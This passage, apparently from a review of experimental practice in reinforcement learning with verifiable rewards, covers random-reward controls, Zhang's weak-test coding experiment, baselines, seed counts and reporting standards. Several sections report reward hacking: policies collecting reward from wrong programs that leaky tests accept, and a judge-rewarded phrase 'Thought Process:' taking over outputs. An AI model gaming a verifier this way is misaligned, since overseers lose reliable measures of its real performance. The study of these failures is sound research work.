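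The researchers also use these results to argue that contamination doesn't explain the gains, because the distilled Llama model improved and the small Qwen model, which may be contaminated, did not. But they state that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement doesn't rule out recall. The stronger models also differ from the Qwen models in their earlier training, and the researchers let them write longer responses, so strength is not the only possible reason for their gains.

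OLMo-2 is a counterexample. One checkpoint studied by Mao and colleagues started at 13.5% accuracy on the synthetic problems and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. A later checkpoint started at about 20.5% and lost an average of 6.6 points over 32 runs.

### Two checkpoints, the same responses and coin flips

Mao and colleagues argue that how much a model can gain from training depends on its initial state in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. A model normally trains on its own responses, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their quality from the model's capacity to learn from them. To separate the two, Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards.

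The earlier checkpoint came from the end of the main stage of pretraining. The later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a more selective mixture. Each generated four responses to each of 500 synthetic problems. The team then trained both checkpoints on each set of responses, without clipping, and repeated this 16 times with new responses and coin flips.

| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint trained on them | Starting accuracy | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
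|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set of responses. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward, so that number can't explain the difference.

The size of the difference is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. The gap in mean gain was 3.9 points (95% interval −5.1 to 14.8) with the earlier checkpoint's responses and 10.7 points (3.3 to 19.0) with the later checkpoint's responses. Of the six statistical tests the team had planned before the experiment, only one was significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that with the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint's score moved further from its starting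 point, in either direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the later checkpoint is easier to change than that it is more likely to improve.

The starting scores also depend on the method of extracting answers. The checkpoints sometimes answered a problem and then generated another one, and the main scoring method could take a number from the generated problem. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the first answer, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%. Training lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the source of the responses, and raised the later one's to 38.4% or 39.3%. The later checkpoint still benefited more, but by this measure it started out weaker.

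Format affects the large gains as well. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage of pretraining, 15 of 96 random-reward runs ended with an accuracy of at least 50%. When the scorer also required the answer format requested in the prompt, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. The models were giving more correct numbers, but usually not in that format.

### How updates that average zero can change a policy

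Mao and colleagues also show mathematically why the starting model matters when the average update is zero. Let f be a smooth measure of the policy's behaviour and η the size of the training step. For small steps, one update changes f on average by about

(η² / 2) × tr(H × C).

C is the covariance of the random updates, which describes how widely they scatter and in which directions. H describes how f curves in those directions, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. If f curves upward, a step in one direction gains more than the opposite step loses, as in the earlier example of a 10-point gain and a 2-point loss. The losses are larger if f curves downward.

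Both H and C depend on the model, and C also depends on the prompts, so two models can respond differently to the same coin-flip rewards. The formula doesn't predict which model will improve, and it is only approximate, because accuracy is not a smooth measure and practical optimisers modify the raw update.

Smaller groups also make the random updates scatter more. All else equal, C is about 1.76 times as large with groups of four as with groups of eight. In the set of 55 runs, a third of the random-reward runs with groups of four gained more than 10 points, and none with groups of eight did. But in an earlier search of 1,224 runs, such gains were about equally common with both group sizes (11.4% and 10.9%), so it remains unproven that group size affects accuracy in general.

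### Training on prompts with no problem to solve

Mao and colleagues also changed the prompts while keeping the rewards random. They started from the later OLMo-2 checkpoint that scores 20.5% and tested it on real word problems after each run. In three of the conditions below, the prompt contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a certain format.

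| Training prompt | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Best final accuracy | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and real problem | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and question on another subject | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

The model could improve a great deal without seeing any maths problems in training, and the runs that included real problems had the lowest average.

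Scores rose or fell by more than 10 points in half the runs that used the instruction with random tokens, and in none of the runs that used random tokens alone. The difference in large gains, 4 runs against 0, could easily be chance. The team also removed digits and words such as "answer" from the prompts with only random tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

Other models' scores also varied widely after training on the instruction with random tokens. Over eight runs, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 44.3% to 50.8%, with final scores between 0% and 91.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%, although one run reached 64.0%.

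### Which observations each account explains

In the table, "partly" under model strength means the account explains why random rewards might harm a model less, but not why the model improves. "Possibly" means the account is compatible with the observation but predicts it only with further assumptions.

| Observation under random rewards | Clipping | Memorised answers | Model strength | Starting state |
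|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains on MATH-500 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| It can also gain without clipping | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| It does not gain steadily on newly generated arithmetic | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Many Llama and OLMo models do not gain | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| OLMo-2 gains on synthetic problems when no token is clipped | No | No | Partly | Yes |
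| A more accurate OLMo-2 checkpoint gains less | Possibly | No | No | Possibly |
| Two checkpoints differ after training on the same responses and rewards | No | No | No | Yes |
| OLMo-2 gains after training on an instruction and random tokens | Possibly | No | No | Yes |

The starting-state account fits the most observations, partly because it is the least specific. Mao and colleagues measure what a model can gain from random rewards by training it with those rewards, so the account can't yet predict which untested models will improve. The contamination account makes more specific predictions, which match the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B well. No single account explains all the results, and the gains on Qwen and OLMo-2 may have different causes.

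### What this means for a random-reward control

Tests of a verifier should use problems that the model can't have memorised, such as generated problems or ones written after its training data was collected. The control is still necessary with these problems, because OLMo-2 made large gains on generated ones.

Testing several model families helps show whether a result depends on one model's habits or training data. The control run should use the same prompts, group size and answer extraction as the verifier's run, because the OLMo-2 results varied with all three.

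The number of runs matters just as much. The eight runs from the checkpoint that gained 26.8 points on average ended at 2.5%, 5.0%, 16.0%, 17.5%, 59.0%, 67.5%, 77.0% and 77.5%. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean gain is about −1 to 54 points. With this much variation, estimating the mean to within 10 points would take roughly 40 runs, which most research groups could do only with small models or short runs.

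Reporting the best run can reverse the conclusion. In the experiment with an instruction and random tokens, 4 of 32 runs gained more than 10 points, but the average fell by 3 points. If one run in eight produces such a gain, the best of eight runs will show that gain about 66% of the time. Finding the best run also requires the correct answers, so it brings correctness back into an experiment meant to exclude it.

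Choosing the best moment within a run causes the same problem. Among the 96 runs on later OLMo-2 checkpoints, 35 reached 50% accuracy at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at that level at the end. Fixing the final step in advance and averaging all the runs at that step avoids both kinds of selection.

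## Experiments that could refute a claim about a verifier

A paper that reports success with a verifier may be making any of four claims. Each can be false while the others are true, so readers need to know which claim a bad result would have refuted.

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The verifier is accurate | On the policy's own responses, a trusted check finds an error rate above the stated limit |
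| Its reward caused the gain | Repeated runs with an uninformative reward gain just as much |
| It trains better policies than a rival | In repeated runs that differ only in the verifier, even the upper end of the interval for its lead falls short of the lead claimed |
| A static audit predicts where training will go wrong | Tasks that passed the audit produce wrongly rewarded responses as often as tasks that failed it |

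These tests can refute a claim only if it includes a number. For example, "the verifier accepts fewer than 5% of this policy's wrong responses" can be refuted, but "the verifier is accurate" is too vague. If a trusted judge finds 200 wrong responses and the verifier accepted 20 of them, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is about 7% to 15%. The whole interval is above 5%, so the claim is false. Testing whether the verifier's rewards caused an improvement also requires a random-reward control, and testing whether the verifier beats a rival requires stating the smallest lead that would matter in practice.

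### Weak tests against stronger tests

In July 2026, Zhang published a training experiment of the kind Rajan had called for in an audit of coding tasks. It used MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks with a few tests each, and MBPP+, which adds many more tests. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of the tasks for 400 steps, using the original tests for the reward in one arm and the added tests in the other. Both arms had the same tasks, compute and five random seeds.

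Each trained policy then made eight attempts at each of 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 tasks from a second collection, HumanEval+. Zhang scored both arms with the added tests. The gap is the pass rate of the policies trained on the added tests minus that of the policies trained on the weak tests.

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and looks for evidence of one. Zhang used a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the weak tests do cost something, here at least 1.5 points, and looks for evidence against that. The 1.5 points are the non-inferiority margin, the smallest loss that would count as a failure. The rule was:

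reject "the gap is 1.5 points or more" if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap is below 1.5.

The gap was 0.20 points, and the upper bound was 0.75. Five other ways of calculating the bound gave values from 0.70 to 1.07. The experiment therefore refuted the claim that the stronger tests would train a policy at least 1.5 points better in this set-up. With the same gap but an upper bound of 2 points, the result would have been inconclusive.

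Both arms beat the untrained model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. But the study had no third arm with random rewards, so it doesn't show whether either reward caused the improvement.

### What Zhang fixed in advance

A margin means little if the researcher picks it after seeing the gap. Zhang preregistered the study, writing down the split of tasks, the margin, the numbers of steps and seeds, and the expected direction of each effect before the data existed.

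Zhang reports two failed trials, both run before training, of a method for labelling programs as truly wrong. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. In the second, later evidence overturned 6 of 20 labels, and Zhang afterwards calculated that the trial had only about a 1% chance of passing. Zhang then abandoned sampling and examined every false positive from the main runs.

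The paper calls a result confirmatory if the plan named the test in advance, and exploratory otherwise.

| Finding | Status |
|---|---|
| The held-out gap is below 1.5 points | Confirmatory |
| The audit predicts which tasks will collect false positives | Confirmatory |
| False positives do not grow over 800 steps | Confirmatory |
| About half of the false positives are truly wrong programs | Exploratory |
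| The untrained models already made the same mistakes | Exploratory |
| Weak tests do more harm on held-out tasks that resemble them | Exploratory |

The last finding relies on a grouping that Zhang chose after seeing the data. Of the 128 held-out MBPP tasks, 47 had original tests that let some wrong programs through. On these, the policies trained on weak tests scored 1.60 points lower (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82), while on the other 81 there was almost no difference. There were 106 reasonable ways to define the group of weak tasks, and after adjusting for that choice, the p-value was 0.09 under two methods and 0.39 under a third. Five tasks accounted for 60% of the apparent harm, and the effect had the opposite sign in one of the replications.

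### Where the extra training reward came from

The policies trained on weak tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the others. Someone comparing the two reward curves would have concluded that training on weak tests produced a much better policy.

The reported rates show where the difference came from. About 58.8% of the rollouts in the weak-test arm earned a reward. Some 50.0% passed both suites and 8.8% passed only the original tests. In the other arm, 50.4% passed the added tests. Nearly all the extra reward therefore went to programs that the added tests would have rejected. (The paper describes the 8.8% as a share of rewarded rollouts in one place and of all rollouts in another. Only the second fits the other figures. As a share of rewarded rollouts it is about 15%.)

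A program can fail the added tests and still be correct. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives and classed 47.57% as truly wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. In many other cases, the added tests were at fault. For example, one task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The correct answer for "Aaa" is 1, but the added tests accept only 0 because their expected values came from a faulty reference program. Other added tests used inputs that the task had ruled out or required more than the description stated. Zhang's estimate fell from 68.84% as the checks became stricter, so a false-positive rate based only on a second test suite may be too high.

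### What the audit predicted

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and ran both test suites on them. A task's leakiness is the share of its programs that fail the added tests, counting only programs that pass the original tests. If 10 programs pass the original tests and 4 of those fail the added tests, leakiness is 0.4.

Across 216 tasks, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with false positives in training, and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. If the audit had been useless, the two would have been unrelated. On the 77 tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the remaining 173.

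A clean audit result was less reliable for individual tasks. Training rollouts exposed weak tests in 74 tasks that the audit had marked clean. The audit missed them because it had too few passing programs to examine, typically 14 per task.

The correlation is also easier to achieve than it may sound, because the audit and the training measurement use the same two suites and a small model can change only a limited amount in 400 steps. If the policy keeps making the same mistakes, the two numbers have to agree. The result is still informative, because a policy that had learned new tricks on other tasks would have weakened the correlation. But it supports only the claim that an audit can locate wrongly given rewards. The evidence that an audit can also locate damage to the policy is weak and comes only from the exploratory result on the 47 held-out tasks.

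### Did training teach the mistakes?

A policy may collect undeserved rewards because training taught it to exploit the tests, or because it was already making mistakes that the tests accept. Zhang used a base-model control to distinguish these explanations. The control took new samples from the untrained models on 11 tasks that produced false positives throughout training, and kept the programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. If training had taught the policy its typical wrong output, that output should have been rarer among these programs.

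On 9 of the 11 tasks, the wrong output was at least as common before training as after it. The count is 7 or 10 under other ways of combining the models. On one of the exceptions, the wrong output rose from 50% to 94.5%. Overall, the results favour the view that the weak tests mostly selected mistakes the models already made.

GRPO had some opportunity to reinforce these mistakes. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the added tests, so all the positive advantage went to false positives. Even so, false positives' share of the rewards stayed roughly flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

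### Two more model families

Zhang set three criteria for a successful replication, then repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek and a Llama model. The criteria applied to the DeepSeek model, which met all three: the audit had to predict where false positives would occur, flagged tasks had to have more false positives than clean tasks, and at least 10% had to be truly wrong.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
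|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of audit with rewarded false positives | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| False-positive share of rewards, flagged minus clean tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Share of false positives that are truly wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |
| Advantage of added tests on weakly tested held-out tasks | 1.60 points | −1.39 points | positive, but uncertain |

The bottom row did not replicate, and the main result did not replicate everywhere. In both comparisons on held-out MBPP tasks with Llama, the upper bound on the gap was above 1.5 points. Zhang plausibly attributes this to Llama's wider intervals, but a loss of 1.5 points remains possible for that model.

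The 800-step runs had the same problem. With the DeepSeek model, Zhang had an 80% chance of detecting growth in groups with only false positives if it reached 0.43 points per 100 steps. With Llama, Zhang had only a 37% chance of detecting a rise of about four points over the whole run. Finding no growth is therefore much stronger evidence with the DeepSeek model than with Llama.

### "No large effect here" is not "no effect"

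Zhang writes that five seeds could not reliably detect a true gap of about 0.2 to 1.5 points, so the result does not show that weak tests do no harm.

A loss in that range could matter because these policies learned so little. Training raised the pass rate by about 2 points, averaged over all the held-out tasks. A margin of 1.5 points would have been roughly three-quarters of that gain, and the upper bound of 0.75 points is still more than a third of it. The same margin would be strict in an experiment where training gained 30 points, so a margin is easier to judge next to the gain from a trusted reward.

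The study also used only short programs and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and every run used the same 250 training tasks. A larger policy trained for longer might pass weak tests in ways that these models did not. The study's only author made the final ruling on every disputed program, and language models did much of the coding and cross-checking.

The comparison is also harder to interpret because it is between two different suites, not between a suite and an improved version of itself. The added tests replaced the original ones, and for 313 of the 378 MBPP+ tasks the suites had no test in common. About 1.4% of the rewards in the stronger arm went to programs that failed the original tests. Scoring the held-out tasks with the added tests should, if anything, have favoured the policies trained on such tests, which makes the small gap more convincing. For the two replication models,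 Zhang also scored the programs with both suites together, which changed the difference between the arms by at most about 0.1 points.

Many papers rely on a non-significant difference, which is a weaker argument because it can simply mean that there were too few runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe a case from their own image-classification work. They wanted to show that the true difference between two training methods was less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The observed scores were within 0.006 of each other, but with two runs per method, they had about a 3% chance of showing it. An 80% chance would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

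They used an equivalence test, which is similar to Zhang's test but two-sided. It supports a claim of no meaningful difference only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ, where δ is a margin set in advance. Zhang's interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, so it would pass with a δ of 1.5 points but fail with a δ of 0.5.

### Baselines that are too low

A policy can also appear to gain from a verifier when the experimenter has underestimated the starting model's score. Chandak and colleagues compared the baselines in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with scores published elsewhere for the same models. Most of the papers reported lower baselines, and in several cases the trained model scored below the better measurement of the untrained model.

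In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the same model at 64.3% with settings tuned for each model. Against that baseline, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5.

Subtracting the new baseline from the trained model's score is unfair, however, because the two scores come from different set-ups. Better settings might have raised the trained model's score too. The comparison shows that the original gain is poorly supported, but not how large it was. Measuring the gain would require testing both models under the same improved settings, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release trained models and individual outputs.

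*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested released models from before and after RLVR on mathematics, and scored the same outputs with two kinds of program. Those from public evaluation code mostly looked for the answer in a particular place, such as a box. Lyu's own program accepted any clearly stated answer, boxed or not. On 500 science questions, one pair of models showed a gain of 30.6 points when scored by a program that read only boxes, but 9.8 points when scored by Lyu's program. The model from before RLVR had often given the right answer in an ordinary sentence.

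Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to answer format. With language models rather than his program reading the responses, the figure was 77%.

The correction varies across problems and models. On ordinary mathematics problems, both the trained and untrained models boxed nearly all of their readable answers, so programs that read only boxed answers missed little. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. A researcher therefore can't assume that a low baseline adds a standard amount to every result and has to score the outputs again, which takes no further training.

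Some gains remained when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published models under common settings. Three methods applied to Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its MATH-500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. On AIME 2025, the same policies scored between 7.8% and 10.7%, compared with 8.7% for the original model. Most of the policies built on a small model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant improvement, including three for which the original team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points.

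### Unequal sampling budgets

A comparison can favour one model if that model gets more attempts or a higher output limit. Among the papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, some used one answer per AIME problem and others averaged over 64, and output limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Averaging over more attempts makes a score more precise but doesn't raise it on average. A short output limit can lower a score by cutting off responses before they reach the answer. If training has made a policy's responses shorter, a short limit will lower the untrained model's score more.

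A score that counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that is right 30% of the time on every problem, with independent attempts, would solve 30% of problems with one attempt and 76% with four. Comparing a trained policy's four attempts with an untrained model's one would therefore show a 46-point gain even if training had no effect.

Even when two models get the same number of attempts per problem, that number can change the conclusion. Of the policies trained from the DeepSeek-R1 imitator, only DeepScaleR clearly improved. It led its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.2 points with ten. Training had made it more reliable on problems the starting model could already sometimes solve, but had enabled it to solve almost no new ones.

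Training budgets also need to match. If a slow verifier causes one run to stop after fewer updates, or if one run discards unanimous groups and samples replacements, the runs differ in more than the reward. Zhang avoided this by giving both arms the same number of steps and the same compute.

### Too few seeds

Changing the random seed changes the result even if nothing else changes. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, calculates how many runs per arm a claimed gain requires. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the standard formula, which for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level is roughly

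runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between independent training runs. With a σ of 5 points, a 5-point gain needs 16 runs per arm, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99.

These numbers don't carry over to every experiment, because σ varies so much. Zhang's five seeds produced a far narrower interval than the formula would give for a σ of 5 points. One of the reported intervals implies that the gap between paired runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points, so five pairs were enough to rule out a gap of 1.5 points. Detecting a true gap of 0.2 points at that level of variation would take about 140 pairs.

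Researchers often report how much a single trained model's score varies when the test is repeated. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the test of each trained model with new sampling seeds. The standard deviation was mostly 2 to 8 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and usually under 2 points on MATH-500. They recommend at least ten repetitions on small benchmarks. However, repeating the test doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced a worse model.

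*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating a fine-tuning recipe with the same data and settings, changing only the seed, which controlled the order of the data and some initial weights. The variance between runs was about twice the variance from sampling test questions. The repeated runs served as a control, since a difference between two recipes has to exceed the difference between runs of the same recipe to be attributed to the recipes.

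More test questions can't replace more runs. In Knopov and Shvai's model, the variance of a method's average score is

(σ² + v) / n,

where n is the number of runs, v is the variance from the choice of test items, and each run gets its own sample of items. A larger test set shrinks v and leaves σ² as it was. When all runs share one benchmark, as they usually do, extra runs also can't show whether a difference would hold on another benchmark.

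### Choosing the checkpoint afterwards

Scores also go up and down within a run. If ten checkpoints have the same true accuracy and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Comparing the best checkpoint from each arm doesn't fully remove this bias, because the arm with noisier scores or more checkpoints benefits more. Comparing only the best checkpoints can also hide a later collapse, as it did with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge.

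Fluctuations within a run can't be used as σ in the formula either. *What Broke & Why* warns against this because successive checkpoints come from the same training run and share the chance factors that affected it.

In Zhang's exploratory result on weakly tested tasks, the apparent harm depended heavily on the training step chosen. It averaged 0.11 points at step 100, 0.74 at step 200, 0.90 at step 300 and 1.60 at step 400, but it grew steadily in only one of the five seeds.

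## What rigorous reporting would require, compared with current practice

Readers can't detect most of the problems described so far unless papers report the relevant details. For example, if authors publish only their best checkpoint, readers can't see that the policy later collapsed. Gupta and Joshi therefore end their review with a reporting protocol and tie each item to results from the studies they surveyed. The table lists the main items and the failure each would reveal.

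| Item to report | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Verifier's identity, version and extraction settings | Scores that differ because of how a program reads answers |
| Both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training | Errors that a benchmark of other models' responses missed, or that grew during training |
| Oracle reward beside the training reward | A policy that earns more reward without improving |
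| Seeds, or the variance between runs | A result that depends on luck |
| More than one model family | A result that depends on one family's habits or training data |
| Random- and format-reward baselines | A gain that doesn't require accurate verdicts |
| Benchmarks newer than the model | Recall of memorised answers |
| Released verdicts and code | Scoring mistakes that outsiders can find only by checking the outputs |

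### Describing the verifier and its errors

The protocol asks authors to describe the training verifier and, separately, the program that grades the final test. Xin found large differences between two configurations of Math-Verify and writes that papers almost never state which configuration they used, but gives no count.

The choice of final grader can decide whether training appears to help or harm a model. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, the team trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false conjectures, then tested whether it still recognised true theorems. Their original grader could take the last "true" or "false" anywhere in a response as the answer, even if the model had run out of tokens while still reasoning. Under that rule, the untrained model scored 86% and one of the trained models 69%. When the team counted only responses that committed to an answer,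 the scores were 27% and 65%. The paper gives both sets of scores, so readers can see how much the result depends on the grader.

Authors also need to state the denominator of each error rate. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. The false-negative rate is instead the share of correct responses that were rejected. If the verifier had rejected half of all responses and accepted no wrong ones, its false-negative rate would have been about 28%.

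Reports need both error rates because a verifier can do well on one and badly on the other. A reward model in the same review accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. For model-based verifiers, the protocol adds tests with deceptive responses. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge rewarded. Testing the judge on a few stock phrases before training might have exposed this weakness.

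### Recording what happens during training

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how to track an oracle reward. It reports the share of responses that the verifier accepts, the share that are correct, and the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The researchers took these measurements at four points in training, using eight prompts with four responses each, and repeated the training with five seeds. With 32 responses, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of at least 17 points, or about 8 points after pooling all five seeds. A check this small would reveal a collapse in accuracy but could miss a slow decline.

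Without an oracle reward, authors should limit what they infer from the training curve. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model on feedback from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. The average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The paper says the reward measures how well the model optimised the checking pipeline, not necessarily progress on the original tasks.

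Repeated runs can change a conclusion. The counterexample team compared a sparse reward, which gives no partial credit, with a dense reward, which does. On a test that asked directly whether a theorem was true, the sparse reward was ahead by 11, 1 and 19 points in three runs and behind by 15 in the fourth. With only the first run, the team could have claimed an 11-point advantage. They limited their claim to another test, on which the sparse reward was ahead by 22 to 42 points in every run.

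Averages over runs can mislead too. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge averaged 655 false positives per run over ten training runs, but the median was 168. A few runs must have been much worse than the rest, so a single run would probably have made the problem look smaller than it was.

Under the protocol, researchers would also report results on individual problems and accuracy with several attempts. In a study of training on majority votes, models' accuracy with one attempt stayed level or rose, even though they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

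When a majority vote replaces the answer key, papers should report the share of correct rewards as well as the share of correct labels. In one such experiment, 37% of the labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Even when a label is wrong, most wrong responses don't match it, so they correctly earn 0. In another experiment, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

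### Model families and test problems

Researchers still need to test several model families when they use newer models. Yan and colleagues, in their study of memorisation, report that Qwen3-8B also made large gains when rewarded for wrong answers, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed low. A result on Qwen3 alone could have the same weakness as the earlier results on Qwen2.5.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows why a benchmark's age matters. In a partial-problem memorisation test like the earlier one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 80% of each problem. It correctly answered 58.0% of MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. AIME 2025 is already older than many current models, so authors need to choose new test problems as models change.

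Some teams instead remove benchmark problems from their training data, but the removal method also needs testing. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) examined a filter that removes training problems similar in meaning to test problems. At its loosest setting, 52 of 59 sampled removals were different problems that the filter had wrongly flagged. The number of problems removed is therefore a poor measure of how much contamination a filter has found. Even a perfect filter can't remove what a model learned in pretraining, so the protocol also includes a test of memorisation.

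### How current papers compare

Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Some of the 44 may also use other models, but few results are independent of the Qwen family. Most tasks are mathematical, and few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi selected studies about reward errors, so papers that use a verifier only as a tool may report less about it.

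The table covers the reporting in four recent works: the counterexample paper, Zhang's experiment with weak tests (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026), the noise-correction study by Cai and colleagues, and *Olmo 3*. They are examples of relatively detailed reporting, not a representative sample.

| Item | Counterexample paper | Zhang | Cai and colleagues | *Olmo 3* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Releases the program for each theorem | Names both test suites | Describes the answer checker and names the second model, TinyV 1.5B | Describes a verifier for each domain, with the judge's token limits |
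| Check on verdicts or tests | An author judged 177 verdicts | The author reviewed all 2,821 false positives in the main runs | A second model rechecks about 10% of rejections | The team ran generated code tests on model-written solutions |
| Repeats | Four seeds for the main model | Five seeds in the main experiment | Average over five seeds | Main benchmark scores average three runs |
| Families trained | Qwen, Gemma | Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama | Qwen, Llama | Olmo |
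| Rewards compared | Sparse and dense | Weak and stronger tests | Corrected and uncorrected | Partial credit and all-or-nothing, for code |
| Test problems | New counterexample problems and older benchmarks | MBPP+ and HumanEval+ | Six mathematics sets, including AIME 2025 | Broad set, including AIME 2025 |

Each reward comparison in the table is between two informative rewards, so it can show which one works better but not how much a policy would gain from an uninformative reward.

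Two other papers make such comparisons with careful controls. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) added a judge's preferences to a reward for correctness and format, and kept the policy, training settings, evaluation and seeds the same. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared partial credit with a pass-or-fail reward, using the same number of steps and episodes. Partial credit did much better at writing code (93.5% vs. 71.0%) but only slightly better at repairing annotations (76.7% vs. 75.2%).

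Detailed reporting also lets readers find weaknesses the authors may have missed. For some coding problems in *Olmo 3*, a model wrote both a solution and its tests. The team kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed. Deleting a faulty test improved the verifier, but if the solution was wrong, the deleted test had caught a real mistake, and similar mistakes could then earn a reward. Checking a sample of the deleted tests by hand would show which case was more common.

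*Olmo 3* also reports that a weaker comparison uses evaluations from only one run. In that comparison, reinforcement learning raised one starting model's average score by 1.8 points and another's by 1.4. Readers therefore know not to make much of the 0.4-point difference.

### A human audit of 177 verdicts

The counterexample paper's audit is one of the more useful examples of good practice. The author who judged the responses confirmed 99 of the 101 acceptances and 74 of the 76 rejections, 173 of 177 verdicts in total (97.7%).

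The paper reports a false-accept rate of 2.0%, which is the share of audited acceptances that were wrong (2 of 101). The false-positive rate is usually defined as the share of incorrect responses that are accepted. Because the team sampled accepted and rejected responses separately, estimating that rate also requires the overall acceptance rate. If the verifiers accept half of all responses, as they roughly did on the test set after training, the audit implies a false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 2.6%. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the share of acceptances that are wrong runs from about 0.2% to 7%.

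The four disputed verdicts show why auditors should publish individual cases. The model's answer was rejected in one case because the instructions let it write "Matrix" where the program required a longer name. In the other disputed rejection, the model correctly said that no counterexample existed, because the supposedly false conjecture was true. In the two disputed acceptances, one example didn't contradict the conjecture's conclusion and the other used a badly formed mathematical object. The team says it traced none of the four to a faulty verifier. This is convincing for the rejections but less so for the acceptances, since a verifier that accepts an invalid counterexample has made a mistake whatever the cause.

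The audit also appears to have tested a stricter rule than the reward used in training. A valid counterexample must contradict the conclusion and satisfy all the remaining conditions. According to the paper's formula, the sparse reward gives full credit for contradicting the conclusion alone. After training with that reward, 59% of the policy's test responses contradicted the conclusion, but only 50% also satisfied the conditions. About 16% of the responses that would have earned full credit were invalid. The share was about 15% before reinforcement learning, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the looser rule. But an audit has to test the reward itself, because the reward can be calculated wrongly from an accurate verifier's output.

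### Other standards and their adoption

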